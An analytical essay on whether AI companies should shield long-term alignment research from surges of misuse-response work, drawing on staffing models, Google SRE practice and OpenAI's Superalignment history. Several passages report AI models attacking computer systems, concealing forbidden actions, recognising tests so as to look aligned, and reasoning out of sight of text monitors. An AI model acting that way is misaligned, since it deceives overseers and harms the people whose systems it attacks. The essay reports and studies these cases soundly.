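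The roadmap no longer has a deadline of this kind for alignment research. Anthropic retired its alignment goal in October 2026 while it considered which goals would be most effective. The goal was about making sure Claude follows its constitution, a document describing how the model should behave. The company had done much of what it planned, but had tested its arguments for Claude's alignment less extensively than intended. A separate check on samples of training data had found nothing that existing reviews were missing.

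The remaining goals cover security, misuse, policy and monitoring Anthropic's own AI development. If Karnofsky is right that public goals attract attention and staff, alignment researchers now have a weaker claim on both than their colleagues in security. But they also have one fewer goal to meet, and the failed data check suggests that some of the goals weren't worth meeting.

### Is there a case of a misuse incident doing this alone?

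Karnofsky's post, Anthropic's roadmap and the interpretability teams' explanations of their new priorities all describe safety staff changing what they work on, but none describes a misuse incident that was enough by itself to move alignment researchers. Such cases may have happened without becoming public, since companies rarely announce temporary reassignments.

The roadmap item closest to such a diversion is a goal to automate the investigation of attacks by January 2027. Anthropic explained the goal by referring to sophisticated attempts to use its models for espionage, so past misuse influenced the choice. But the goal belongs to Safeguards, and there is no sign that alignment researchers had to drop other work for it. If the system works with little or no human involvement, as planned, it could make future surges of urgent work smaller.

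The researchers whom Anthropic moved to safeguards and security earlier in 2026 don't fill the gap either, because they had been building models.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger change in an essay. The company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei presented the essay as a sequel to one from September that called for slower AI development. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. According to a reply there by Roger Dearnaley, the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from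 improving models' capabilities to alignment and safety. A company willing to slow down its next model can therefore move people to urgent safety work from model development rather than from its long-term alignment projects.

### Models that misbehave need investigators

The evidence is better for incidents in which the model itself did something wrong. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. Anthropic's team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them down into components that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that over the past year the team had moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science, including new ways of describing how models think.

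Incidents are one reason safety researchers have been diverted to urgent work. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone then has to find out why and explain it in public. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and researchers who can examine its internal activity are well placed to study that. Lindsey wrote that the team had recently invested significantly in such work, citing two investigations of cybersecurity incidents.

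Another reason is that models' written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan something harmful without writing any of it down, a monitor that reads only text will miss it. Lindsey's team therefore wants to improve monitors that inspect internal activity, which would be worth doing even if no model had yet caused an incident.

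The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour, including in situations that the training did not cover. Another reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

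It isn't possible to tell from this how much of the change was due to incidents. They probably sped it up, and they clearly affected what the team worked on. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier for reasons mostly unrelated to emergencies, so Anthropic's team might well have changed direction anyway.

Other alignment researchers at Anthropic have investigated incidents too. Two of the three pieces of work featured at the top of Anthropic's *Alignment* page are about unwanted actions by Claude. One of these, from October 9, covers examples from the company's tests and internal use. Anthropic chooses which work to feature, so this doesn't show how its researchers divide their time.

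Incidents can also occupy researchers outside the company. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Neither organisation reports to OpenAI, so a company's internal staffing rules would not have protected their other projects.

Urgent and long-term work can also be hard to separate in interpretability. These Anthropic researchers stayed on their own team but studied different questions. A rule that kept all of them off incident investigations would have protected their time, but also kept them from some of the best available examples of models misbehaving outside a simulation.

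### Researchers who changed their minds

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and check its progress with practical tests.

Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. In 2024 the team had spent much of its time on these tools, which are meant to split a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Its researchers improved the technical scores, such as how accurately the features could reproduce the original activity, without learning much about whether the tools were useful. They learned more by testing specific predictions. For example, they expected a classifier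 built on these features to do better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders did help reveal unexpected things inside models, but the team decided this did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

Better models had also changed what researchers could study. Newer models showed hints of scheming and could sometimes tell when they were being tested, and many interpretability methods worked poorly on such complicated behaviour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action. When interpretability researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern with a single pair of contrasting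 prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Neel Nanda began with this example when he presented the change of direction in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. It came from an urgent audit of a model that Anthropic was about to release, but it also helped with the long-term question of how to test future models that know they are being tested. If interpretability researchers had been kept off the audit, they would have been interrupted less often, but they would also have had less to learn from.

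Pragmatic research can be long-term. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, though they put extra value on results that would matter if AGI arrives in two to five years. They also allow research driven by curiosity, but only for about two weeks before the researchers look for a practical test of their findings. A researcher who follows this advice can work on a distant goal for years, as long as they regularly see some evidence of progress.

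They did not call for an end to attempts at complete reverse-engineering, which they described as one bet among several. But even when no emergency diverts researchers, choices that make sense for each team can leave a gap in the field. If the Anthropic and Google DeepMind teams both move away from the most ambitious version of the research, fewer people are left to find out whether it can work.

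Researchers can also decide to leave a company. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argued that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety, and that outsiders need to be able to check what the companies are doing. He cited the Hugging Face attack and incidents involving Anthropic's models as signs of growing danger, so incidents may affect researchers' careers by changing their views as well as their assignments. His argument was about the whole industry, so reserving staff time at Anthropic would not have answered it.

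### Incidents pay for some safety work and not the rest

An AI company has commercial reasons to do some safety work even if its managers care little about the distant future. A model that attacks strangers' computers can drive away customers and invite regulation. These risks are much easier to imagine after a serious incident, so the company will want more security, monitoring and investigation. It would probably pay for much of this work even if safety research had no special protection.

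Long-term research benefits less because nobody is waiting to buy a method for aligning a system that doesn't exist yet, and its supporters can't point to a recent incident that their work would have prevented. Money or staff time reserved for monitoring may therefore only replace what the company would have spent anyway, while the same amount reserved for long-term research is more likely to produce work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

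A surge in demand can shrink long-term research while a company's safety effort appears to be growing. Suppose a developer has 60 researchers on near-term safety and 40 on long-term alignment, and an incident creates near-term work for 15 more people. Hiring 15 people would leave the long-term group unaffected. But if suitable candidates are too scarce and the developer moves 15 long-term researchers instead, near-term work grows by a quarter and long-term work falls by more than a third. The company could truthfully announce a big increase in work on monitoring and investigations, even though its total number of safety researchers would be unchanged.

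There is some evidence of commercial interest in safety research, though not of this whole chain of events. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its training delay, so investors at least did not punish it for spending more time on security and alignment. However, a single share-price rise is hard to interpret, and this delay did not follow an incident. OpenAI held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability research startup, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. That suggests some interpretability work has a market, but OpenAI may have had other reasons for its interest.

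The argument also assumes that companies respond sensibly to incidents. Benton's account of competition gives a reason to doubt this, since a company afraid of falling behind may spend too little even on safety work that would benefit it. It may also choose whatever makes an incident look solved. Training a model until it stops showing a bad behaviour in tests is cheaper than finding the cause, and it could teach the model to hide the problem. Researchers who worry about long-term risks therefore still have a reason to work on incidents, and keeping all of them away could make the response worse.

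The experience with sparse autoencoders raises a harder objection to guaranteeing researchers' time. Nanda and colleagues think they would have struggled to conclude confidently that the method deserved less attention if they had not tried it on practical tasks. If a company had guaranteed their time without ever asking for such a test, it might have prolonged a project that they later scaled back. A company can reduce this risk by protecting researchers' time without committing them to a particular method. They could then abandon an approach that fails its tests and start another long-term project, without having to join the next investigation just because they are available.

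## Does a separate response team protect research during a surge?

A separate response team protects research if the company lets extra misuse cases wait instead of borrowing researchers to handle them. This means accepting a backlog, which leaders may not tolerate for long. A simple staffing model roughly estimates how big the backlog could get and how much research the company would lose by borrowing researchers.

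### An illustrative staffing model

This model uses a hypothetical company with 20 responders and 40 alignment researchers. In a normal week, misuse work occupies 14 responders, so the other six can improve their tools or follow up on old cases. Then an eight-week surge creates enough work for 35 responders.

If no researchers help, the response team falls behind by 15 person-weeks every week, where a person-week is the work one trained responder does in a week. By the end of the eight-week surge, the backlog is 120 person-weeks. The team then has six spare people to work through it, which takes another 20 weeks, so the surge disrupts the team for 28 weeks in total.

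To cover the whole excess with borrowed researchers, the company needs this many of them:

*n* = (*D* − *C*) / *p*

Here *D* is the number of responders the surge would keep busy, *C* is the number the company has, and *p* is how much a borrowed researcher gets done compared with a trained responder. Each researcher is away for the length of the surge, *T*, and then needs some re-entry time, *r*, to regain full productivity. The cost to research, in person-weeks, is:

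*n*(*T* + *r*)

If borrowed researchers are as productive as responders (*p* = 1), the company needs 15 of them. With a re-entry time of four weeks, each one loses 12 weeks of research, or 180 person-weeks in total. That is 8.7% of the 2,080 person-weeks that 40 researchers work in a year, ignoring holidays. If borrowed researchers are half as productive (*p* = 0.5), the company needs 30 of them and loses 360 person-weeks of research, or 17.3% of the annual total.

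The company could also train five researchers in response work beforehand and borrow only those five.

| Option | Research lost (person-weeks) | Share of research year | Backlog after the surge (person-weeks) | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow nobody | 0 | 0% | 120 | 20 weeks |
| Borrow 5 cross-trained researchers | 60 | 2.9% | 80 | About 13 weeks |
| Borrow 15 researchers, *p* = 1 | 180 | 8.7% | 0 | None needed |
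| Borrow 30 researchers, *p* = 0.5 | 360 | 17.3% | 0 | None needed |

Borrowing five researchers looks even better when judged by how long cases wait. The backlog is a third smaller and also clears sooner, so total waiting time falls by about half. Five more researchers would remove another third of the original waiting time, and a final five would remove only the last sixth or so. Each group of five takes the same 60 person-weeks from research, so the first few people borrowed save the most waiting time per week of research lost.

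A short surge is a poor reason to borrow researchers. If the same surge lasted two weeks, 15 researchers would do 30 person-weeks of response work but lose 90 person-weeks of research, because each would still need four weeks to get back up to speed. Without them, the response team could clear the backlog in five weeks.

Some of the model's assumptions overstate how much work is lost by borrowing researchers, and others understate it. Researchers probably regain their productivity gradually, and if they average half of it during re-entry, borrowing 15 people loses 150 person-weeks of research rather than 180. But the model leaves out the time responders spend teaching the newcomers, as well as any resignations. If the experience led four researchers to quit and the company took a year to replace them, research would lose another 208 person-weeks, more than it lost to the loan itself.

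AI companies have not published figures for *p* or *r*. The value of *p* must range from close to 1 for work on classifiers to close to 0 for tracing who runs a propaganda campaign.

Two surges like this a year would create 1,064 person-weeks of misuse work, while 20 responders can do only 1,040. The backlog would grow every year, and the company would have to hire more responders, borrow researchers or never handle some cases. A rule against borrowing researchers can work only if the response team has enough people for its average workload, including the surges.

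### Pooled staff and divided staff

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a general argument for sharing staff. If two investigators have separate queues, one may have nothing to do while cases pile up for the other, and sharing a queue prevents this.

Sharing a queue can cut the average wait before someone starts on a case by more than half. Suppose cases arrive at random, take a week on average and keep each investigator busy 80% of the time. Under the standard formulas, which assume that a few cases take much longer than the rest, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) weeks with separate queues and *ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*²) weeks with a shared one, where *ρ* is the share of time each investigator is busy. With *ρ* = 0.8, the wait is 4 weeks with separate queues and about 1.8 weeks with a shared one.

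Sharing a queue only works if both investigators can handle any case equally well. Suppose one specialises in propaganda and the other in hacking, and each needs two weeks instead of one for a case outside their field. If every case goes to whoever is free, about half go to the wrong person, and the average case takes a week and a half. Together they can finish 1.33 cases a week, but 1.6 arrive, so the queue keeps growing. Even if sharing makes the average case take only about 11% longer, cases wait as long as they would in separate queues.

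The two specialists could avoid most of this problem by helping each other only when they have no cases of their own. This doesn't work for alignment researchers, because they always have more research to do. Pooling helps by using time when someone would otherwise be idle, but a borrowed researcher would otherwise be doing research.

Sharing staff in the other direction is also difficult, because few of the six responders with time to spare in a normal week know how to train a neural network. A company could get more of the textbook benefit of pooling within the response team, for example by teaching propaganda investigators to handle simple fraud cases. Responders' skills are more alike than those of responders and researchers, and some responders have quiet weeks.

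### Will leaders accept the backlog?

By the end of the surge, a new case would wait six weeks if the response team took cases in the order they arrived. In practice, the team would start with the most dangerous cases. Its 20 responders can do 160 of the 280 person-weeks of work that arrive during the surge, so the harm from delay depends on which cases make up the remaining 43%. Leaders may accept delays in handling spam accounts, but probably not in handling someone who seems to be planning an attack.

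Some cases also involve outsiders who want an answer. By early October 2026, OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its own agents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI had just notified the government of New South Wales that its agents had accessed a state website, the sixth Australian government site involved. The review investigated models rather than misuse, and its cost doesn't show whether any alignment researchers worked on it. But a company would find it hard to tell a government that a review must wait 20 weeks because the people who could speed it up are busy with long-term research.

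A rule against lending researchers can be worse than a planned loan if leaders abandon it halfway through a surge. Suppose they lend no one for the first four weeks, then send ten researchers for the last four. Even if the ten are as good as trained responders, they do only as much response work as five people could have done over all eight weeks. Research loses 80 person-weeks instead of 60, because twice as many people need time to get back into their projects. The result is worse still if nobody has trained the ten beforehand.

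The company may also follow the rule during the surge but undermine its purpose afterwards. A long backlog is a good argument for hiring responders. But if the company hires five responders in place of five researchers, it gives up 260 person-weeks of research a year, which is more than it would have lost by lending 15 researchers for one surge. Another surge of the same size would leave a backlog of 80 person-weeks, which the larger team could clear in about seven weeks, so each hire could make sense even as research became a smaller part of the company's safety work. This is an inference from the incentives, and there is no public example of a company doing it after a surge in misuse.

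### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company can also promise a research team a fixed share of its resources. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. It dissolved the team in May 2024. The team never got anything close to that share, according to half a dozen anonymous sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

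The promise was too vague to enforce. One source said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's brief summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The two percentages may not refer to the same total. Even if they do, OpenAI could have argued that it was on schedule because most of the compute was not due until 2027.

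In practice, Superalignment got its computing power from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

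Internal politics may have made matters worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Five sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after that, though another said the problem had existed from the beginning. Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win its share of computing power, and he no longer helped lead the team.

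OpenAI promised computing power rather than people's time, so this case tests a rule against borrowing staff only indirectly. The sources were also anonymous, and some may have had grievances against the company. But there were several of them, and Leike had made the same complaint publicly. If the sources are right, OpenAI's leaders broke a prominent public promise without an emergency to justify it. They would have found it even easier to break an internal rule about staff during a crisis.

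A better promise would specify how much the team gets each quarter and who has to approve an exception. For staff, a company could publish how many person-weeks alignment researchers spent reassigned. The company could still break the promise, but the researchers would know within three months instead of four years.

### Are separate teams easier to cut?

Few colleagues depend on a research team that is separate from the rest of the company. If it stops work, no product breaks and no customer complains, and its salaries and computing costs are easy to find in a budget. A researcher who spends half the week maintaining a classifier that screens millions of conversations is much harder to cut, but is also one of the first people a manager would call during a surge.

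OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in a single decision, telling the roughly 25 remaining members that they would be given other work. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the team was "being split up and merged into other teams". Aaronson planned to spend the last months of a two-year leave at OpenAI on safety work such as bringing watermarking closer to use. Watermarking adds hidden signals to a model's output so that people can later identify it, and is mainly a defence against misuse. Because his leave was about to end, his plans are weak evidence of what his colleagues did next.

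Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were clearer about the general direction, which was to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. This choice about what research to do could have reduced long-term work however OpenAI organised its teams. Altman has since been vague about the company's plans. Tech Brew reports that he told The New Yorker it would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

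A company can also lose researchers when it disbands a team. Fortune lists eight who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike resigned, including the cofounder John Schulman. They didn't all leave because of what happened to Superalignment. In the staffing model, a company that lost eight researchers for a year would lose 416 person-weeks, or a fifth of the year's research. It would lose less by borrowing 30 researchers during the surge.

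It is hard to tell whether Superalignment's researchers would have fared better inside other teams from the start. Nobody can compare them with a similar group at OpenAI that had no separate identity, and the team had unusual problems, especially its leader's role in firing the chief executive. The case shows that a company can quickly cut a separate team, but not that separate teams are cut more often.

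### The case for a separate team

The fate of Superalignment is also an argument for separate teams, because outsiders noticed it. Reporters could compare OpenAI's promise with what happened. If OpenAI had spread the same 25 people across its product teams, they might have lost just as much research time without anyone outside the company finding out.

Small favours are especially hard to notice because there is no reassignment for a manager to approve or count. Suppose the researchers in the staffing model sit with the response team, and each spends half a day a week answering questions, checking a classifier or joining a call about a difficult case. Over a year, that takes 208 person-weeks, or 10% of all research time, which is more than lending 15 people for the whole surge.

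Separate reporting lines make it less likely that a surge will pull researchers off their work, because the research manager has to approve each request and can put in writing how long a researcher will be on loan. An executive who overrules the manager has to decide openly that the case matters more than the research. Responders will drop some requests when they find they can manage without help, but some useful five-minute conversations will also be lost.

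Separate teams may also make unwelcome results easier to report. A researcher who finds that a safeguard misses many attacks may have to tell the manager who approved it. If that manager also decides on promotions, the researcher has a reason to soften the finding. A head of research who isn't responsible for the safeguard has less to lose by passing the finding on.

A named team also gives regulators, reporters and the company's staff someone to hold accountable for a judgement about a dangerous model. TNW made this point when it covered the disputed change to OpenAI's Preparedness team.

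OpenAI's recent decisions don't fit this argument very well. In August 2026, after the reported change to Preparedness, the company slowed work on its next model because it found that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that around the start of October the company shelved the launch of another model that had failed its own safety tests. So OpenAI staff could still produce unwelcome findings, and leaders acted on at least some of them. But these findings were about danger in the company's newest models at a time of intense public attention. A report that long-term research has fallen six months behind is easier to ignore, and no public case shows how an AI company treats one.

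The argument for separation is therefore stronger for researchers' time than for their findings. Even protecting their time depends on a manager who will refuse requests and a more senior executive who usually supports that manager. Superalignment was a separate team but lacked that support after Sutskever lost his influence.

### David Robinson and missing redundancy

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that companies building the most advanced AI should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake would not be enough to cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny reported that he thought OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appeared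 was bound to cause occasional failures, which were getting bigger as models improved.

Robinson's explanation for leaving resembles the problem of urgent work displacing long-term work. He wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they rarely had a chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. The hurry he described came from successive launches rather than misuse, so a separate misuse-response team would probably not have given him more time. He wrote mainly about the company's culture, so applying his argument to response-team staffing is an inference.

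A response team has redundancy if it can call on people whom nobody else needs when a surge begins. Researchers on loan don't qualify, even if they are trained for the work. Counting the same five people as both alignment researchers and emergency responders may cause little trouble if the only emergency is a wave of fraud. But if one of the company's models breaks into someone else's systems in the same month, the investigation may need those five people too.

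Robinson's warning that failures are growing is also a problem for any plan that relies on borrowing researchers. In the staffing model, a surge that creates work for 40 people instead of 35 would occupy all 40 researchers if they were half as productive as responders. Even if they were just as productive, a surge that creates work for 60 people would leave nobody doing research. A company that uses its researchers as a reserve could therefore run out of them quite suddenly.

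OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. If it does this consistently, it may have fewer emergencies, which would protect research better than any staffing rule. But people could still misuse the models already on the market.

Before Robinson left OpenAI and called for more redundancy, William Saunders, a former researcher there, had done the same. Futurism's *Safety Theater* reports that he wanted the company to be more like NASA's Apollo programme, which had enough redundancy to bring the Apollo 13 crew home after a serious failure. When Business Insider pointed out that Apollo had its own safety oversights, Saunders replied that no new technology is free of risk and that he wanted OpenAI to take all reasonable precautions.

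To handle the surge in the staffing model without a backlog or borrowing researchers, the company would need 15 more responders, and in a normal week 21 of its 35 responders would have no urgent work. It would pay for 780 extra person-weeks a year to save 180 person-weeks of research. If protecting research were the only aim, the company would do far better to hire 15 more researchers and lend some of them out when necessary. The case for spare responders therefore has to rest mostly on the harm a slow response would do to the people fraudsters and hackers are targeting.

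## What happened in other fields that separated emergency work from long-term work?

Organisations outside AI have protected long-term work from emergencies, but a separate team wasn't enough. They also needed a limit on urgent work, or a senior manager who would defend the team. The evidence comes from running Google's services, developing new products, launching new businesses and securing Windows. None of it involves AI safety research, so how well it applies to an AI company depends on how similar the work is.

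### Google's limit on urgent work

Google's site reliability engineers keep services such as Gmail running. They respond to alerts when something breaks, handle requests from users and write software to prevent future breakdowns. The urgent work can easily crowd out the software writing, because a growing service produces more alerts, which leave less time to prevent the next ones.

Google therefore limits operational work (alerts, requests and routine manual tasks) to 50% of these engineers' time. The group's founder explains the rule in Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on the subject. Managers measure how the engineers spend their time, and if a team goes over the limit, they send the excess work to the service's developers, for example by reassigning bugs to them or having them take turns responding to alerts. This ends when the team's operational work falls back to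 50%. Managers can also add engineers to the team without giving it more to run.

Developers who have to deal with their own service's failures have a reason to make it more reliable. An AI company can't give fraudsters a similar incentive, but it can choose who handles the extra cases. If a new feature attracts a lot of abuse, the product team that launched it could help before anyone asks alignment researchers. Product engineers may be no better than those researchers at tracing a propaganda campaign, but using them would not take time away from research. Anthropic made roughly this choice in 2026 when it moved product engineers to security and related work.

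Google averages its limit over a few quarters or a year, so teams can still do short bursts of urgent work. A team could spend eight weeks entirely on urgent work and still meet the annual goal by keeping such work to 40% of its time for the rest of the year. In quarterly surveys described in Google's *Eliminating Toil*, engineers reported spending an average of about 33% of their time on operational work, though some reported none and others 80%. In a group of six, each engineer is on call or acting as backup for two weeks out of every six, so on-call duty alone sets a minimum of 33%.

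Microsoft's training page *Key SRE principles and practices* calls the 50% figure "somewhat arbitrary" but a reasonable goal for many people. That figure would be far too high for alignment researchers. In the illustrative staffing model, half of their time would be 1,040 person-weeks a year, nearly three times what the company loses by borrowing 30 researchers for a surge.

### Interruptions or projects, but not both

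In Google's *Dealing with Interrupts*, a manager of several reliability teams recommends that engineers know each morning whether they will work on projects or handle interruptions, and ideally do only one of these for a whole week. The manager estimates that an engineer loses a couple of hours of productive work to a 20-minute interruption, because the engineer has to switch attention twice. The manager also advises that engineers on call for a week should not expect to make any progress on their projects, and that someone else should take the shift if a project can't wait.

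If this estimate is right, short questions use up far more time than it takes to answer them. Suppose 40 researchers each answer one 20-minute question a day from the response team. Together, the answers take about 13 hours, less than a day's work for two people. But if each interruption uses up two hours, the group loses 80 hours, or a day's work for ten people. Having two researchers answer questions full-time would save the equivalent of eight people's work, as long as those two could answer everything.

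Google's engineers reached a similar conclusion by trial and error. They wrote in ;login: (2016) that spreading requests across a whole team made the workload uneven and project completion dates hard to predict. Giving the duller requests to the newest members only burned them out. Having engineers take turns handling requests full-time worked better.

This arrangement can fail too. Speakers at a Google (2015) talk gave two reasons: the people on duty may get too many interruptions, and some interruptions need a particular specialist. Both problems are likely during a surge of misuse. If only one researcher understands a classifier that attackers have learned to evade, the response team can't wait for that researcher's turn on duty.

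### How two Google teams became overloaded

Some of Google's reliability teams have become overloaded despite the limit, and Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* describes two of them. In mid-2016, two-thirds of a storage team left for other jobs within a short time. The remaining engineers listed all their work on a whiteboard and looked for tasks they could drop, simplify or hand to someone else. They dealt with a backlog of several months in two days. Almost none of the tasks they had set aside for a second look turned out to be worth resuming.

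A team in Zürich had a harder time after it lost two people while taking on new services that produced more alerts. Its manager, who also ran two other teams, disagreed that it was overloaded. The problem went on for months, until senior management appointed a new manager who ran no other teams. The engineers then silenced repetitive alerts, brought in colleagues from elsewhere and returned one service to its developers. They could have returned a service earlier, but had not seriously considered it because their team had never done so. A research manager's right to refuse requests for staff could become just as useless if nobody ever uses it.

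These are Google's own accounts, and they don't compare similar teams with and without the limit. The protected projects also reduce the engineers' future urgent work, which makes up for some of the time the limit takes away from it. Long-term alignment research is unlikely to reduce next month's fraud cases, so its defenders can't promise the response team much in return.

### How firefighting creates more fires

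In product development, *firefighting* means unexpectedly moving people to fix problems discovered late in a project. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) presents a mathematical model of how firefighting can spread from one project to the next.

The company in the model launches a product every year, and each product takes two years to develop. In the first year, engineers do early work such as finding out what customers need. In the second, they design and test the product. The same engineers work on both stages, and the product closest to launch has priority. If they skip early work to rescue this year's product, next year's design will contain more errors. Fixing those errors will then leave them less time for early work on the product after that.

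In a simplified version of the model, the share of early work that the engineers complete this year is:

*f* = (*N* − *B* / (1 − *e*)) / *A*

*N* is the number of tasks the engineers can do in a year, *A* is the number of early tasks, and *B* is the number of design tasks. The error rate, *e*, is the chance of getting a design task wrong. Corrections can also go wrong, so completing *B* tasks takes *B* / (1 − *e*) attempts on average. A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

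In Repenning's basic example, engineers have capacity for 3,600 tasks a year, with 180 early tasks and 1,500 design tasks to complete. The error rate is 18.75% if they did all of the early work the year before, and 75% if they did none. If they did 35% of it, the error rate is about 55% and the design takes around 3,357 attempts. That leaves time for about 243 other tasks, more than the 180 needed for next year's early work.

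If the company does only 30% of the early tasks, the design takes about 3,582 attempts. That leaves time for just 18 early tasks, or 10% of the total. A year later, the design takes up all the company's time and it does no early work. With these numbers, the tipping point is about 31%. Below it, the company never recovers unless something else changes, even with a normal workload.

In Repenning's full simulation, the company recovered from a 20% increase in workload lasting one year, but never recovered from a 25% increase. In the simplified equation, with the same basic values, the company can recover from an increase of almost 90%. The exact limit depends heavily on the details of the model, so an AI company shouldn't treat 20% as a safe amount of extra work.

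More generally, the busier a company is, the less extra work it can tolerate before it tips. To be certain of recovering, the company in the example would need capacity for 6,000 tasks a year, almost three times the 2,026 it needs when everything goes well. Paying for that much spare capacity would wipe out the savings from doing the early work. Taylor and Ford (2006) later found similar tipping points within single projects, according to the paper's abstract, but they also relied on a model.

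### The rescue that looked like a success

*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) bases its model on more than five years of research, beginning with case studies of four US manufacturers. The researchers spent over 15 months at one of these companies, interviewing development teams and watching products launch.

One example was a project, referred to as Project X, at a maker of recreational products. It started late, and the team rushed the early work. A few months before the launch, prototypes revealed serious flaws. Developers worked almost nonstop, senior managers provided more people, and the product launched on time, which pleased the company. But many of the extra engineers came from other projects, whose schedules managers did not change. Those projects then moved into design before their early work was ready, which led to more firefighting.

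Managers find this hard to learn from because a rescue helps one project quickly but may harm others years later. They may also blame engineers for neglecting early work they weren't given time to do. Repenning and colleagues recommended keeping some staff unassigned, cancelling poorly prepared projects early, and changing the schedule of any project that loses people. They also advised companies not to reward last-minute rescues, because engineers who see colleagues promoted for them have little reason to prevent problems quietly.

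The field research is good evidence that companies take people off early-stage projects and fail to account for the harm this does. The evidence for a sharp tipping point is weaker, because it comes from simulations rather than from measurements of a company before and after it reached one.

Repenning's vicious cycle occurs only if the neglected work would have saved more effort than it took. That may be true of some safety research, such as building a better classifier, but long-term alignment research probably wouldn't prevent many misuse cases next year. Putting misuse response first would still delay that research, but the delay wouldn't necessarily make the next surge worse.

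The cycle is a bigger danger inside the response team. If a surge in cases takes up the time responders normally spend improving their tools, the tools become outdated and later cases take longer. Borrowing a few researchers might even prevent this if it frees responders to continue that work. A company should therefore protect the response team's preventive work as well as the alignment researchers' projects.

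### Separate units with shared leaders

In 1991 the organisation theorist James March distinguished between *exploitation*, making better use of what an organisation can already do, and *exploration*, looking for new possibilities. Exploitation tends to bring quicker and more certain rewards, so it can crowd out exploration. Alignment research is mostly exploration, while misuse response is mostly exploitation, though investigators also have to work out how to deal with new kinds of attacks.

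*The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) examines 35 attempts to launch breakthrough products or services in 15 business units across nine industries. As the paper uses the term, an *ambidextrous* organisation puts the new work in a separate unit but keeps that unit's leaders closely involved with the rest of senior management.

| Design | How the company organised the new work | Attempts | Success rate |
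|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Within its existing departments | 7 | About 25% |
| Cross-functional | In a team within the company but outside the normal management hierarchy | 9 | 0% |
| Unsupported | In an independent unit outside the company's normal organisation and management | 4 | 0% |
| Ambidextrous | In an independent unit with close ties to senior management | 15 | Over 90% |

Seven of the eight initiatives that switched to an ambidextrous design then did much better, and two of the three that switched away from it did much worse. The older businesses also usually held steady or improved under the ambidextrous design but often declined under the others. The one exception was when the new product was meant to replace an existing one, in which case the functional design worked just as well.

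USA Today tried both kinds of separation. In 1995 the newspaper set up its website as an independent operation on a different floor, with staff hired from outside. The website made a small profit but grew slowly. Newspaper executives saw it as a competitor and had little reason to help, so it ran short of money and lost talented staff. The website's head wanted to separate it from the newspaper completely, but the paper's president, Tom Curley, decided it needed closer ties.

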